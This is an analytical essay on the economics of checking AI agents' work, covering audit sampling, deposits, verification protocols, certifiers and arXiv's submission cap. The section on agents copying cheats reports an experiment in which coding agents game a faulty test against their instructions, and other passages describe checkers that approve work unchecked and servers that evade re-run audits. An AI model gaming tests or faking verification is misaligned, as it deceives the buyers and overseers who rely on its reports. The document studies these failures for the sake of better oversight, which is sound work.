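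But an error rate doesn't measure the size of the losses. Britain's tax authority audits some returns at random to find out how many are wrong. According to the IFS, a British research institute, 36% of self-assessment taxpayers audited this way had underpaid, by £2,320 on average. But the economist Arun Advani, who studied these audits, wrote in the New Statesman that most of them owed less than £1,000, while 2% of self-assessment taxpayers owed most of the missing £7.4 billion. A random sample of 100 taxpayers would include two of those people on average, and about one sample in eight would include none. A buyer who worries about large losses should check more of the tasks that could cause them, much as banks select payments by risk. The buyer should also keep a separate random sample to measure the error rate.

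### Making cheating unprofitable

Deterrence depends on what the seller expects to lose. Suppose a seller that cheats on a task gains g compared with doing it honestly, and ends up F worse off if an audit catches it. If the buyer audits a random share a of tasks and every audit is accurate, cheating earns the seller (1 − a)·g − a·F on average. That is a loss whenever

a > g / (g + F)

Take a one-cent task on which the seller can save 0.8 cents by cheating, and suppose a check costs $1. Without a deposit the buyer would have to audit every task. Deposits bring the audit rate down quickly:

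| Deposit forfeited if caught | Audit rate required | Audit cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cents | 9.1% | 9.1 cents |
| 80 cents | 1% | 1 cent |
| $8 | 0.1% | 0.1 cents |
| $80 | 0.01% | 0.01 cents |

A check costs 100 times as much as the task, so even a 1% audit rate costs a cent per task, which is the full price of the work. Reducing the auditing cost to a tenth of a cent per task takes a deposit of about $8, or 800 times the price of the task.

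The deposit also has to grow with the number of tasks it covers. Suppose a seller has 1,000 of these tasks open at once, with one $8 deposit covering all of them and an audit rate of 0.1%. If it cheats on every task, it gains about $8 and has a 63% chance of losing the deposit, so it comes out nearly $3 ahead on average. The buyer can ask for a larger deposit or finish its audits before giving the seller more work.

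An audit rate that deters cheating may be far too low to measure quality. A buyer who audits 0.1% of 10,000 tasks checks only ten. If all ten are clean, the buyer can rule out only error rates above about 26%. The buyer then has good reason to think the seller isn't cheating, but knows very little about how often the seller's honest work is wrong.

### Why random audits can beat certain ones

The economics behind this sum predates AI agents. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Catching offenders costs money, but raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders care only about the average penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them very heavily.

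Becker pointed out that this depends on how offenders feel about risk. He cited estimates for seven serious crimes in which the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the punishment. In his theory, that means the offenders liked taking risks, so a tiny chance of a huge penalty would deter them poorly. It may also be a poor deterrent for an operator who can replace a discredited agent with a new one, because the operator risks only the deposit.

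*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a firm that knows what its project earned and an investor who must pay for an audit to find out. In the basic contract, the firm pays a fixed sum in good years. If it reports a bad year, the investor always audits it and the firm pays less, much as a borrower does in bankruptcy. Townsend showed that auditing only some of the bad reports can make one side better off without hurting the other.

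For example, suppose a firm earns $100 in a good year and $20 in a bad one, and owes the investor $60 or $10 respectively. If an audit catches it reporting a bad year when the year was good, it loses the whole $100. In a good year, an honest firm keeps $40, while a lying firm keeps $90 without an audit and nothing with one. If every bad report is audited, a lying firm ends up $40 worse off than an honest one, which is a larger penalty than is needed to deter lying. An audit rate just above 5/9, or about 56%, is enough, because lying then earns slightly less than $40 on average. (The formula above gives the same answer, with a gain of $50 and a loss of $40 relative to honest reporting.) The investor receives the same payments as before, and honest firms in bad years avoid nearly half of the audits.

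Townsend noted that the audit rate could fall almost to zero if penalties could grow without limit, but the firm in this example has only $100 to lose. Polinsky and Shavell (1991), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, start from the standard result that the best fine can be everything a person owns, since this allows the lowest rate of detection. They show that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people, and may be below that of most people. A market for agents has a related problem when it requires the same deposit from every seller. An $80 deposit saves on audits but shuts out honest newcomers who can't raise the money.

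A buyer can partly avoid this by rewarding honesty as well as punishing cheating. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, found that in very general circumstances a tax authority should audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports prove truthful. In the audit formula, a reward for passing an audit has the same effect as an increase in F. A seller with no deposit would stay honest at an audit rate of 0.1% if it received $8 for every audit it passed. The rewards would average 0.8 cents per task, so the buyer could lower the ordinary price from 1 cent to 0.2 cents to pay for them. The seller would then have to wait an average of 1,000 tasks between the rewards that make up most of its income.

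### Who checks when nobody cheats

The calculations above assume that the buyer carries out the audits it has announced, but it has a reason not to. If the threat works, the audits find nothing, and each still costs $1. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) describes this problem. Once reports are honest, a costly audit no longer benefits the party that pays for it. Random audits are also hard to supervise. If a buyer did no audits this week, an outsider can't tell whether none came up in the random selection or the buyer skipped them to save money.

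A checker paid to review the work may also cut corners, a problem that *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the verifier's dilemma. Because most work is honest, the checker can approve everything without looking, collect its fee and nearly always be right.

Paying checkers only for the cheats they catch doesn't solve this. If a check costs $1 and catching a cheat pays $8, checking is worthwhile only when more than one task in eight is bad. When fewer are bad, checkers stop looking and cheating becomes profitable again. The system therefore tends to settle with some sellers still cheating. *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) cites an analysis that found this kind of outcome in most existing decentralised systems, where no central company runs the computers.

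Their own protocol makes the audits automatic and pays for them whether or not anybody cheats. For requests to an AI model, it works like this:

1. The buyer sends a request to a server picked at random, which returns its answer.
2. With a fixed probability, the protocol then picks a second server at random, and the buyer sends it the same request.
3. If the answers match, both servers receive the full fee and the buyer gets a discount.
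4. If they differ, the other servers vote on who was honest. A result needs two-thirds of the votes, and a dishonest server forfeits its deposit.

A lazy checker gains nothing here, because a made-up answer won't match an honest one. Honesty is every server's best choice if the audit rate is above

C / ((1 − r)·(R + S))

where C is the cost of running the model, R is the fee, S is the deposit and r is the largest share of servers that can collude. When nobody colludes, this is the same as g/(g + F), because a cheat saves C, and if caught loses both the deposit and the profit on an honest job. If a fifth of the servers collude, the required rate rises by a quarter.

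The protocol also makes each audit much cheaper. The buyer pays for a second run of a one-cent task instead of a $1 inspection, so auditing 1% of tasks adds an average of a hundredth of a cent per task. As with any re-run, the two answers can match and still be wrong.

Zhang and Wang also assume that dishonest answers match only if the servers collude. This is doubtful for AI models. The protocol gives both servers the same random seed and requires arithmetic that always gives the same result, so two servers that independently switch to the same popular small model will produce identical answers and pass the audit.

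*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that accepts results by default and re-runs them only on request. The server's operator publishes an encrypted, signed record of each request and reply, which anybody can challenge for a fixed period. If someone does, a committee repeats the computation inside trusted hardware. The operator loses its deposit unless about two-thirds of the members get exactly the same output.

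Such a severe test is fair only if honest runs always match. Alves and colleagues found no differences in 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip, and their special routines for multiplying numbers ran at 95–98% of normal speed. No results matched across two different types of chip.

Challengers and committee members receive part of any forfeited deposit, so they earn nothing from deposits when operators are honest. To give people a reason to keep checking, the design adds "light audits", in which a few randomly chosen checkers re-run a request and may receive a small payment from customers' fees. A light audit can't take the deposit by itself, but it can lead to a full challenge. Whether the design deters cheating depends on how often audits happen, and the people who govern the system have yet to set that rate and pay for it.

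Wang and colleagues respond to the dilemma by auditing the checkers. Each checker must commit to the internal values it got from running the model before a random draw determines which of them it must reveal. A checker that skipped the work is likely to reveal wrong values and lose its deposit. Wang and colleagues estimate that a check takes about 1% of the computing used in the original run. But their formula counts only the prompt, which they assume is a hundredth of the text, and the checker must also read the reply. Karvonen and colleagues' estimate of a fifth to a third of the original computing is probably closer for most requests.

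### What random tax audits achieved

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a tax audit experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. In the second year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

Kleven and colleagues found that people who had been audited later declared substantially more of the income that only they could report. Letters threatening an audit also raised reported income, and raised it more when they stated a higher chance of an audit. This fits the deterrence formula, in which a cheat responds to the audit rate it expects.

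Most Danes paid what they owed mainly because third parties, such as employers, also reported their income, however, and not because of audits. A working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* estimates that people evaded tax on only 0.3% of the income that third parties reported, but on 37% of the income that they alone reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* concludes that low evasion owes more to this information than to any moral reluctance to cheat. The same may be true of agents' work. When the buyer has an independent record, such as the original price list in the earlier example, cheaply comparing every delivery with it makes cheating difficult, and the buyer can keep the expensive audits for work that has no such record.

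*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) examines more than 53,000 random audits in Britain. Taxpayers reported more tax for five years after an audit, and this extra tax made up 60–65% of the total revenue from the audits. A buyer who counts only the errors that an audit catches could therefore miss more than half of the audit's value.

However, only people whose audits had found errors changed what they reported, as you would expect if the others were already honest. The effect also lasted longer for stable sources of income, perhaps because the authority can use one audit to estimate the next year's income. If so, part of the benefit comes from the information an audit provides, and a buyer would need to keep records of each seller to get that part.

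Sellers of agent work may respond more sharply to audit rates than taxpayers do. Few taxpayers know their real chance of being audited, but a seller can often read the audit rate in the market's rules and work out whether cheating is profitable. Raising the rate from just below the point where cheating stops being profitable to just above it could therefore deter nearly all the sellers who do this calculation.

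### Weak checks, honest mistakes and rare disasters

The deterrence formula assumes that an audit always recognises a cheat. If it catches only a share d of them, the required audit rate becomes

a > g / (d·(g + F))

A check that catches only 20% of deliberate faults requires five times as many audits as one that catches them all. With an $8 deposit, that means auditing 0.5% of the one-cent tasks instead of 0.1%, at a cost of half a cent per task. With a 2-cent deposit, even auditing every task wouldn't be enough, because the formula gives a required audit rate above 100%.

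Honest sellers make mistakes too, and a check may not distinguish mistakes from cheating. If 5% of an honest seller's work is wrong, and the check catches 80% of errors but also rejects 10% of good work, it would reject 13.5% of the seller's audited deliveries. With an $8 deposit and an audit rate of 0.1%, the seller would lose its deposit about once in 7,400 tasks. If it makes 0.2 cents of profit per task, it would earn about $15 over those tasks and lose $8 of it.

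Raising the deposit and lowering the audit rate makes an honest seller's losses rarer but larger, and the average stays at about 0.1 cents per task. Honest sellers would still have to raise their prices or leave. Large deposits therefore suit tests that honest work always passes, such as an exact re-run, better than judgements about a translation. Even an exact re-run can go wrong. While testing their system, Alves and colleagues found mismatches caused by faulty computer memory, which they fixed by turning on error correction. Without that fix, an honest operator with a bad memory chip could have lost its deposit.

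The gain from cheating also varies from job to job. An $8 deposit with a 0.1% audit rate is enough to deter a seller who would save 0.8 cents by cheating. But if a job lets the seller steal $50, the buyer would have to audit about 86% of such jobs to deter theft with the same deposit. A patient thief could do thousands of small jobs honestly while waiting for that one. The buyer has to base the deposit on the largest gain available to the seller, or check every high-risk job and sample only the rest.

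The same goes for rare, unintended disasters. No penalty can deter an accident that the seller doesn't know how to prevent, and a 1% sample misses 99 out of 100 accidents. If one output in 100,000 would do $1 million of damage, the average loss is $10 per task, so a reliable $1 check would be worth making on every task. Yet a buyer who tests 299 outputs and finds no errors has almost no evidence about a fault that rare. To apply the break-even rule, the buyer has to estimate such risks from other sources, such as past accidents or tests designed to provoke the fault.

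### When agents copy accepted cheats

So far, each seller has decided whether to cheat by comparing gains and losses. AI agents can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports this from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

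Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check had labelled code in the file as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This shows that a single cheat that gets through can raise the error rate of the agents around it, an effect the deterrence formula leaves out. These agents had no deposit to lose, so the experiment doesn't show that penalties would fail.

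Catching a cheat afterwards only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record still cheated. Honest agents could help by posting a warning in the team's chat, but this worked less well once the cheat had been accepted. With a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% did if it was already labelled as accepted.

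A system that accepts work by default and audits it later therefore gives cheats time to spread, at least if other agents can see the work in the meantime. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. A buyer could also keep new work out of shared records until the audit period ends, although the experiments didn't test that.

Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them used problems that an honest agent could not pass. Agents would have less reason to copy a cheat in work they can do honestly. Cheating also carried over to new problems only some of the time. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those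 that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared.

Vaid also put one cheating agent into each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. This time, no work carried an "accepted" label. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after Vaid planted the cheating agent to 30% three rounds later.

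A random sample would have measured the error rate correctly in any of those rounds, even though the agents copied their errors from each other, as long as every output had the same chance of selection. Checking 299 outputs from a single team would reveal little about the other teams. But even a random sample's result would have gone out of date within a round or two. For a buyer of 100,000 tasks a day, checking one sample of 299 outputs each day at $1 a check adds 0.3 cents to the cost of each task. If cheating can nearly triple within an hour, the buyer needs a new sample every hour, which raises the added cost to about 7 cents per task.

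## How markets and firms avoid repeated checking

Sampling saves a buyer from checking every task, but a hundred buyers may still each check the same seller. If each buys 299 checks at $1 apiece, together they spend $29,900 to learn one error rate, which the first buyer could have told the others. Ordinary markets have the same problem, and economists have long studied how sellers, buyers and firms avoid it.

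In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why companies employ people when they could buy every piece of work on the market. He answered that using a market has its own costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a separate contract for each exchange. Economists now call these transaction costs, and usually include the cost of enforcing the contract, which covers checking what the seller delivered. A firm does a job in-house when that costs less than the market price plus the transaction costs.

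Oliver Williamson developed Coase's idea into a theory of which arrangement suits which deal. *The Governance of Contractual Relations* starts from the simplest kind, which the legal scholar Ian Macneil described as "sharp in by clear agreement; sharp out by clear performance". Buying a converted price list is like this, because a program can confirm that the seller has done what was agreed. In Williamson's theory, the parties to less clear-cut deals tend to move towards long contracts or common ownership when they deal with each other often, face an uncertain future and have invested in the relationship.

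### Who measures, and how often

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972) argued that firms exist because joint work is hard to check. When two people lift heavy cargo into a truck together, nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each of them worked, so either can slack off and leave more of the effort to the other. They write that measuring each person's contribution to such work is "more expensive by an order of magnitude" than measuring work done separately (quoted in Kling, *Alchian and Demsetz on Specialization and Firms*).

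One solution is a central party that contracts with each team member, so that the members don't need contracts with one another. A team of ten then needs 10 contracts instead of 45. The central party watches the work and keeps whatever is left after paying everyone. Unlike a checker who earns money only by catching cheats, it gains whenever the team works well, so it has a reason to keep watching when nobody is cheating.

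*Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* (Barzel, 1982) examines the cost of measuring ordinary goods. In one example, a sports shop sold trainers at little more than a third of the usual price because their size markings were missing. Measuring the shoes and convincing customers that nothing else was wrong with them would presumably have cost the shop more than half the retail price.

Both sides of a sale have a reason to measure the goods, since the seller doesn't want to give away too much and the buyer doesn't want to receive too little. Buyers also measure to pick out the best items. A customer who wants only the best quarter of a bin of oranges has to examine about four for each one bought, and the next customer examines the rejects again. If the seller sorts the oranges finely enough that picking isn't worth the trouble, each orange is measured only once. Barzel expects competition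 to push sellers to sort this way, because it gives buyers the lowest total cost.

Suppose an agent sells images for 10 cents each, and a buyer's agent spends 3 cents examining one. A buyer who wants only the best quarter must examine about four images for each one it buys, so each purchase costs 22 cents, including 12 cents for examination. If all buyers have the same taste, this effort only decides who gets the better images. But a florist and a law firm want different pictures, so each gains from doing its own examination. In lecture notes on Barzel's paper, Maloney (2004) says that repeated sorting is wasteful when buyers care about the same qualities and efficient when their needs differ.

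Barzel describes several arrangements that save buyers from measuring before they buy. A warranty leaves the measuring to the customer, who easily discovers faults by using the product. It spares a careful buyer from inspecting several new cars before choosing, so the seller can charge extra for those saved inspections as well as for the expected repairs. Barzel expects sellers with warranties to deliver defective goods more often than sellers without them, because their customers can find the defects more easily than they can.

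Suppose a 10-cent task has a 5% error rate and each warranty claim costs 20 cents to investigate. Claims then cost an average of 1 cent per task, and redoing the faulty work costs another half a cent. The total of 1.5 cents is half the cost of a 3-cent check on every delivery. But the seller must be able to confirm that the fault was its own, which is why Barzel thinks warranties are common for new cars and rare for used ones. A warranty also compensates for damage without preventing it, so it suits an invoice program that crashes on its first invoice much better than a translation that gives a patient the wrong dose.

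When nobody can judge the value of something at the time of sale, the buyer and seller can share what it later earns. Publishers pay royalties to new authors partly because predicting a book's sales would cost a lot and the sales will become known anyway. A shop that can't define "an attractive product page" could pay its designer agent a share of the page's sales. Each side then gets only part of the reward for its own effort, and Barzel notes that publishers who share revenue with authors advertise less.

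A seller with a brand suffers for bad work even without a warranty, because one bad tin of peas damages the reputation of all the others. The penalty is larger when the customer expects to come across the brand again. Barzel predicts that brands will cover more products where quality is hard to measure at the time of sale, and matter less where everything the customer wants to know can be put on a label.

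Bundling prevents customers from picking out the best items. Shops sell apples in opaque bags, and the diamond company De Beers chose the stones that each approved dealer received. A customer who trusts the seller to fill the bag fairly will pay the average value of the contents without inspecting them. A seller of images could likewise offer sealed sets of a hundred. Barzel expects shops that serve passing customers to sell fewer apples by the bag, because strangers have less reason to trust them.

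His evidence for this is examples and casual observation, and he says he made no serious tests. The argument that several people shouldn't all spend resources to learn the same fact is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish why De Beers restricted its dealers' choice. A company with that much market power could have had other reasons.

### Certificates and chains

Repeated checking becomes more expensive as a network gets denser. Among 1,000 agents there are

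1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

possible pairs. If each agent in every pair vets the other, that makes 999,000 checks, or nearly $1 million at $1 a check. A certifier that tests each agent once has only 1,000 certificates to issue. Even if a certificate costs $20, and each partner spends 1 cent confirming that it is genuine, the total is only about $30,000.

But few agents will deal with 999 others. If each deals with ten, separate vetting costs $10,000 and certificates cost about $20,100. At these prices, a certificate pays for itself once an agent has 21 partners who would otherwise each vet it. If certificates last only a month because sellers keep changing their models, the agent needs 21 such partners every month. The saving also requires buyers to want roughly the same thing. A certificate for translating restaurant menus is of little use to a clinic. And since a certificate covers the agent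 and not the piece of work, a buyer with a lot at stake may still want to check the delivery.

In a chain of subcontractors the duplication has a different pattern. At the first hand-off, the buyer checks one piece of work. At the second, the next buyer checks the new work and also rechecks the old. If every buyer rechecks everything upstream, a chain of k hand-offs requires

1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2

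checks. If each result carries evidence that later buyers accept, k checks are enough. Reading that evidence usually costs something too, which the last column of the table puts at a tenth of a check.

| Hand-offs | Everyone rechecks everything | Later buyers accept evidence at no cost | Reading evidence costs a tenth of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 55 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 30 | 465 | 30 | 73.5 |

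Suppose each step in the chain is 10 cents' worth of work and a check costs 3 cents. With one check per step, checking costs 0.3 times as much as the work, however long the chain is. If everyone rechecks everything, checking costs more than the work by six hand-offs and 1.65 times as much by ten. Cheap evidence only delays this problem, and by 30 hand-offs reading the evidence costs more than the checks themselves.

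Barzel points out that the second firm in a chain could pass on its assessment of the first firm's work, but it gains by overstating the quality, so the third firm has to verify the assessment. The assessment therefore needs evidence that is hard to fake and tied to the exact piece of work. A note saying that an agent reviewed the work meets neither condition, but a computer-checked proof meets both because each buyer can run the checker again.

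A second check can be worth paying for when an error would do serious damage, because it catches some of the errors that the first one missed. If a chain relies on one check per step, each check should be a good one, because nobody further along will look again.

A chain of separate firms can avoid the duplication by becoming a single firm. One organisation then monitors every step, instead of each firm monitoring all the steps before its own. Barzel suggests that this is one of the main purposes of a firm. He expects firms to trade with one another at points where output is easy to measure, and to keep the steps between those points in-house. By his reasoning, tinned salmon should be resold more often than fresh salmon on its way to the customer, because it changes less along the way.

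### When everyone relies on one certifier

A central certifier makes mistakes like any other checker, but each mistake affects more agents. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 agents are bad and every check misses a fifth of bad agents. The certifier approves ten of them, and all 999 possible partners of each one rely on the result. If the partners vetted agents separately, each of the 50 would fool about 200 of them. Either way, a partner wrongly trusts a bad agent in about 10,000 cases. But with separate vetting, most of a bad agent's possible partners would reject it and could warn the others, while with a single certifier the first warning comes only after something has gone wrong.

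Sellers also learn what the certifier measures. In Barzel's example, apple buyers can't taste the fruit, so they judge it by colour. Growers then spend money on making apples redder without making them taste better, and a grower who refuses loses sales. On futures markets, where traders buy and sell goods for later delivery, the exchange certifies that a crop meets a written specification, so the buyer doesn't need to know who grew it. Yet people in the trade describe such crops as low quality or even "garbage". Barzel's explanation is that growers have no reason to supply any quality that the specification leaves out. Similarly, an agent that passes a market's standard tests may be poor in ways those tests don't measure.

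A certifier may also benefit from keeping buyers uninformed. Barzel discusses the American Medical Association, the main professional body for US doctors. Strict control of training made doctors more alike, and other rules discouraged them from criticising one another or, until shortly before he wrote, from advertising. He argues that this saved patients from spending money on comparisons they were poorly equipped to make. The same rules could also serve to protect doctors from competition, and his evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A marketplace that certifies agents and earns a commission on their sales would have a similar conflict of interest. Buyers can limit the damage if they can publish their own test results and choose among several certifiers.

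### Which transaction costs are falling

Shahidi and colleagues suggest that AI agents could make transaction costs collapse, an idea they name after Coase. Learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance are mostly office work, which agents may soon do for very little. An agent can request hundreds of quotes at once and keep negotiating for months. They therefore expect large changes in what firms make themselves and what they buy. They also expect verified identities and reputations to make it practical to negotiate over small purchases.

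Catalini and colleagues, by contrast, expect human capacity to verify outcomes to become the scarcest input as everything else gets cheaper. They point out that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. Longer and riskier jobs take more time to judge.

The two sides are mostly talking about different costs. Suppose a firm can do a job itself for 25 cents, including its own checks. An outside agent charges 10 cents, finding it and agreeing terms costs another 10 cents, and checking its work costs 10 more. The total is 30 cents, so the firm does the job itself. If AI cuts the cost of finding the agent and agreeing terms to 1 cent, the total falls to 21 cents and the firm should use the agent. The market has then grown, as Shahidi and colleagues predict, and checking makes up 10 of the remaining 11 cents of transaction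 costs, as Catalini and colleagues would expect. If checking cost 50 cents, the firm would keep the job in-house both before and after the change.

The two papers mainly disagree about monitoring and enforcement. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to cut the cost of both. That is plausible when compliance means that a file arrived on time or a program passed its tests, but much less plausible when someone has to judge whether advice was good. How much of the work that agents trade falls into each category matters more than either theory, and neither paper measures it.

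Catalini and colleagues expect profits to move to whoever can vouch for results. They predict that businesses will sell records of where an output came from and insure outcomes, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". The insurance is close to Barzel's warranty, except that a third party provides it. On a 10-cent task with a 5% error rate and $1 at stake, the insurer would have to charge more than 5 cents to cover its claims. It could afford to test each seller thoroughly because it would spread the cost over all its customers, and unlike a certifier, it would lose money if it approved a bad seller.

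*Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild's comment on Shahidi and colleagues' paper, considers a different cost, that of communication between agents. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt agents first in high-stakes markets such as housing and jobs, where they already hire human agents. Rothschild accepts this for the early stages but thinks much of the later gain may come from cheap, frequent trades, including content that machines buy from one another for less than a cent. Agents could in principle communicate in ordinary language at almost no cost, but large platforms may prevent this by keeping their agents from dealing with outsiders. That would keep customers from leaving and let the platforms take most of the benefit. Rothschild acknowledges that closed platforms are popular partly because they carry less risk.

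Checking is hardest to afford in Rothschild's sub-cent trades, because a person can't buy or check at a reasonable cost. These trades will need either automated checks or very low losses from errors. Rothschild also thinks researchers too often compare agents with an ideal instead of with the people they would replace. Comparing them with people could reduce the cost of checking a little. A buyer who accepted a human freelancer's work after a quick look has no obvious reason to demand much more from an equally reliable agent, unless the buyer is giving the agent more power, such as permission to spend money.

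### Limiting entry when screening falls behind

Shahidi and colleagues also warn that cheap transactions can overwhelm the people who receive them. When AI can write a tailored cover letter for almost nothing, it makes sense for each applicant to apply for hundreds of jobs, but employers then have more applications to read and find it harder to pick the right person. They expect platforms to respond by restoring a cost, such as a fee for each post, or by limiting how much anyone can send.

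arXiv, a website where researchers post papers that have often not yet been through peer review, chose a limit. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions, whose number rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last of these also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how quickly anyone could write papers, so moderators had to restrain only the people far above it. AI has made that limit uncertain. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter can send two papers a month and have three active at a time. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap.

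According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, a small share of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time with low-quality papers, and good papers could wait days or weeks as a result (quoted in Gault, 2026). arXiv had already tried to control the flow with measures that resemble the arrangements above, but the moderators still couldn't keep up (Gault, 2026). From January, new authors needed an endorsement from an existing one, which is a simple kind of certificate. In May, arXiv announced that people who submitted careless AI-written papers would be banned for a year, which works like forfeiting a deposit.

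A cap is easy to enforce, because counting papers takes much less work than reading them, but it ignores quality. If one author writes ten good papers in a month and another generates ten worthless ones, the cap leaves moderators with 16 fewer papers to check, half of them good. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is now letting the number of volunteers determine how much science enters the record. She also notes that rejected papers count towards the limit. That seems harsh on an author who makes an honest mistake, but it gives everyone a reason to submit their best work first.

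Submissions kept rising after the cap took effect, reaching a record 42,152 in October, about 4% more than in September (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). Over the previous two years, the average rise had been just under 3% a month. One month can't show how many papers would have arrived without the cap, and October may be a busy time of year. Still, the cap will probably have a limited effect, because it doesn't stop growth in the number of people who each submit one or two papers. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large groups can take turns submitting, as telescoper (2026) predicted.

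SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, limited submissions by subject instead. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that the site turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators and partly to gain time to write a policy. This stops a surge of papers more completely than a cap does, but it shuts out everyone who works on the subject.

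A market for agents could limit how many offers each seller makes, or charge for each offer. A charge would discourage sellers who expect most of their offers to fail, while those with good offers could earn the money back. A limit works only if the market can tell sellers apart. An agent's operator may only need to open another account to get around it, whereas researchers need willing co-authors to get around arXiv's cap.

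### What to expect when checking costs more than the work

If checks stay expensive relative to the work, buyers have a reason to make each deal larger. Suppose finding a seller, agreeing terms and setting up the checks costs $1 per deal. That is 100 times the price of a one-cent task. To keep this cost to a tenth of what the work costs, a buyer has to order 1,000 tasks at once, or 10,000 if the price falls to a tenth of a cent per task. Much of the trade between agents may therefore consist of large orders or subscriptions, even if the individual tasks and payments are tiny.

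Vetting costs should also keep buyers with the same seller for longer. If vetting a new seller costs $20 and a rival offers one-cent tasks at a 10% discount, the buyer saves a tenth of a cent per task and needs 20,000 tasks to recover the $20. A seller who expects years of orders also has more to lose by cheating. But a seller who knows the buyer won't leave can raise its price, and newcomers will struggle to win customers unless they pay for the vetting themselves.

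More work is likely to stay inside firms, particularly intermediate steps that are hard to judge. A firm that runs its own agents can read their records and doesn't need proof of which model ran. No subcontractor is trying to sell it anything, though it still has to check for honest mistakes. By Barzel's reasoning, a firm might buy converted price lists from strangers, since a program can test them, but keep the notes and drafts behind a research report in-house. This fits Reid and colleagues' finding that firms mainly connect agents for coding, where one agent directs temporary helpers. That finding is weak evidence, because new technology often starts inside firms for other reasons. More in-house work may not require more employees, since Catalini and colleagues expect AI to let one person do as much as a traditional start-up.

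Platforms can offer outside sellers some of the same advantages by vetting each one once for all buyers. If a buyer would otherwise spend 3 cents checking each task, and the platform can do it for 0.3 cents, the platform can charge almost 3 cents and keep nearly all of the saving. Competition between platforms would lower that charge, but only if buyers can switch. Switching is harder when a seller's record of good work stays on the old platform, because somebody then has to pay for the vetting again.

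## The cost of knowing who an agent is

A ban, a cap on offers or a record of good work only helps if others in the market can tell when they are dealing with the same party again. An agent can prove part of this almost for free by signing each message with a secret key. Anyone can check this digital signature with the matching public key. Checking it takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a millisecond and costs far less than a thousandth of a cent.

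A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed the message, but not who the holder is or how many other keys they have. If a translation agent signs Monday's and Tuesday's paragraphs with the same key, the clinic knows that both came from one key holder, but not whom to pursue if a mistranslation leads a patient to take eleven doses. To find out, somebody has to link the key to an accountable person or company. This office work costs dollars and might include looking up a company's registration, confirming that the applicant may act for the company, and updating the record when keys or staff change.

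### One identity check, many jobs

An identity check is a set-up cost, so a check that costs K adds K/N to each of the agent's N transactions. Suppose K is $5 and each job costs one cent:

| Jobs done under the identity | Identity cost per job | Multiple of the task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | 500 |
| 500 | 1 cent | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 cents | 0.1 |
| 500,000 | 0.001 cents | 0.001 |

An agent that works for years can spread the cost of an identity check over many jobs, but an agent created for a single job can't. One solution is to check the principal once and let it vouch for its agents, as in the Chinese scheme that verifies each person once. N is then the total number of jobs done by all of the principal's agents. If linking a new agent costs 0.01 cents, a principal with 5,000 single-job agents pays 0.11 cents per job, including the cost of its own check.

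The value of knowing an agent's identity depends on what the buyer can do with it. Suppose pursuing a claim costs $50 and recovers half of the loss on average. A $1 loss would not be worth pursuing. But if one job in 10,000 does $1,000 of damage, knowing whom to pursue recovers an average of $450 after costs per 10,000 jobs, or 4.5 cents per job. A $5 identity check would then pay for itself after about 110 jobs. For small losses, knowing the identity mainly lets the buyer refuse to deal with the same party again, which fails if that party can return under another name.

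### When new names are free

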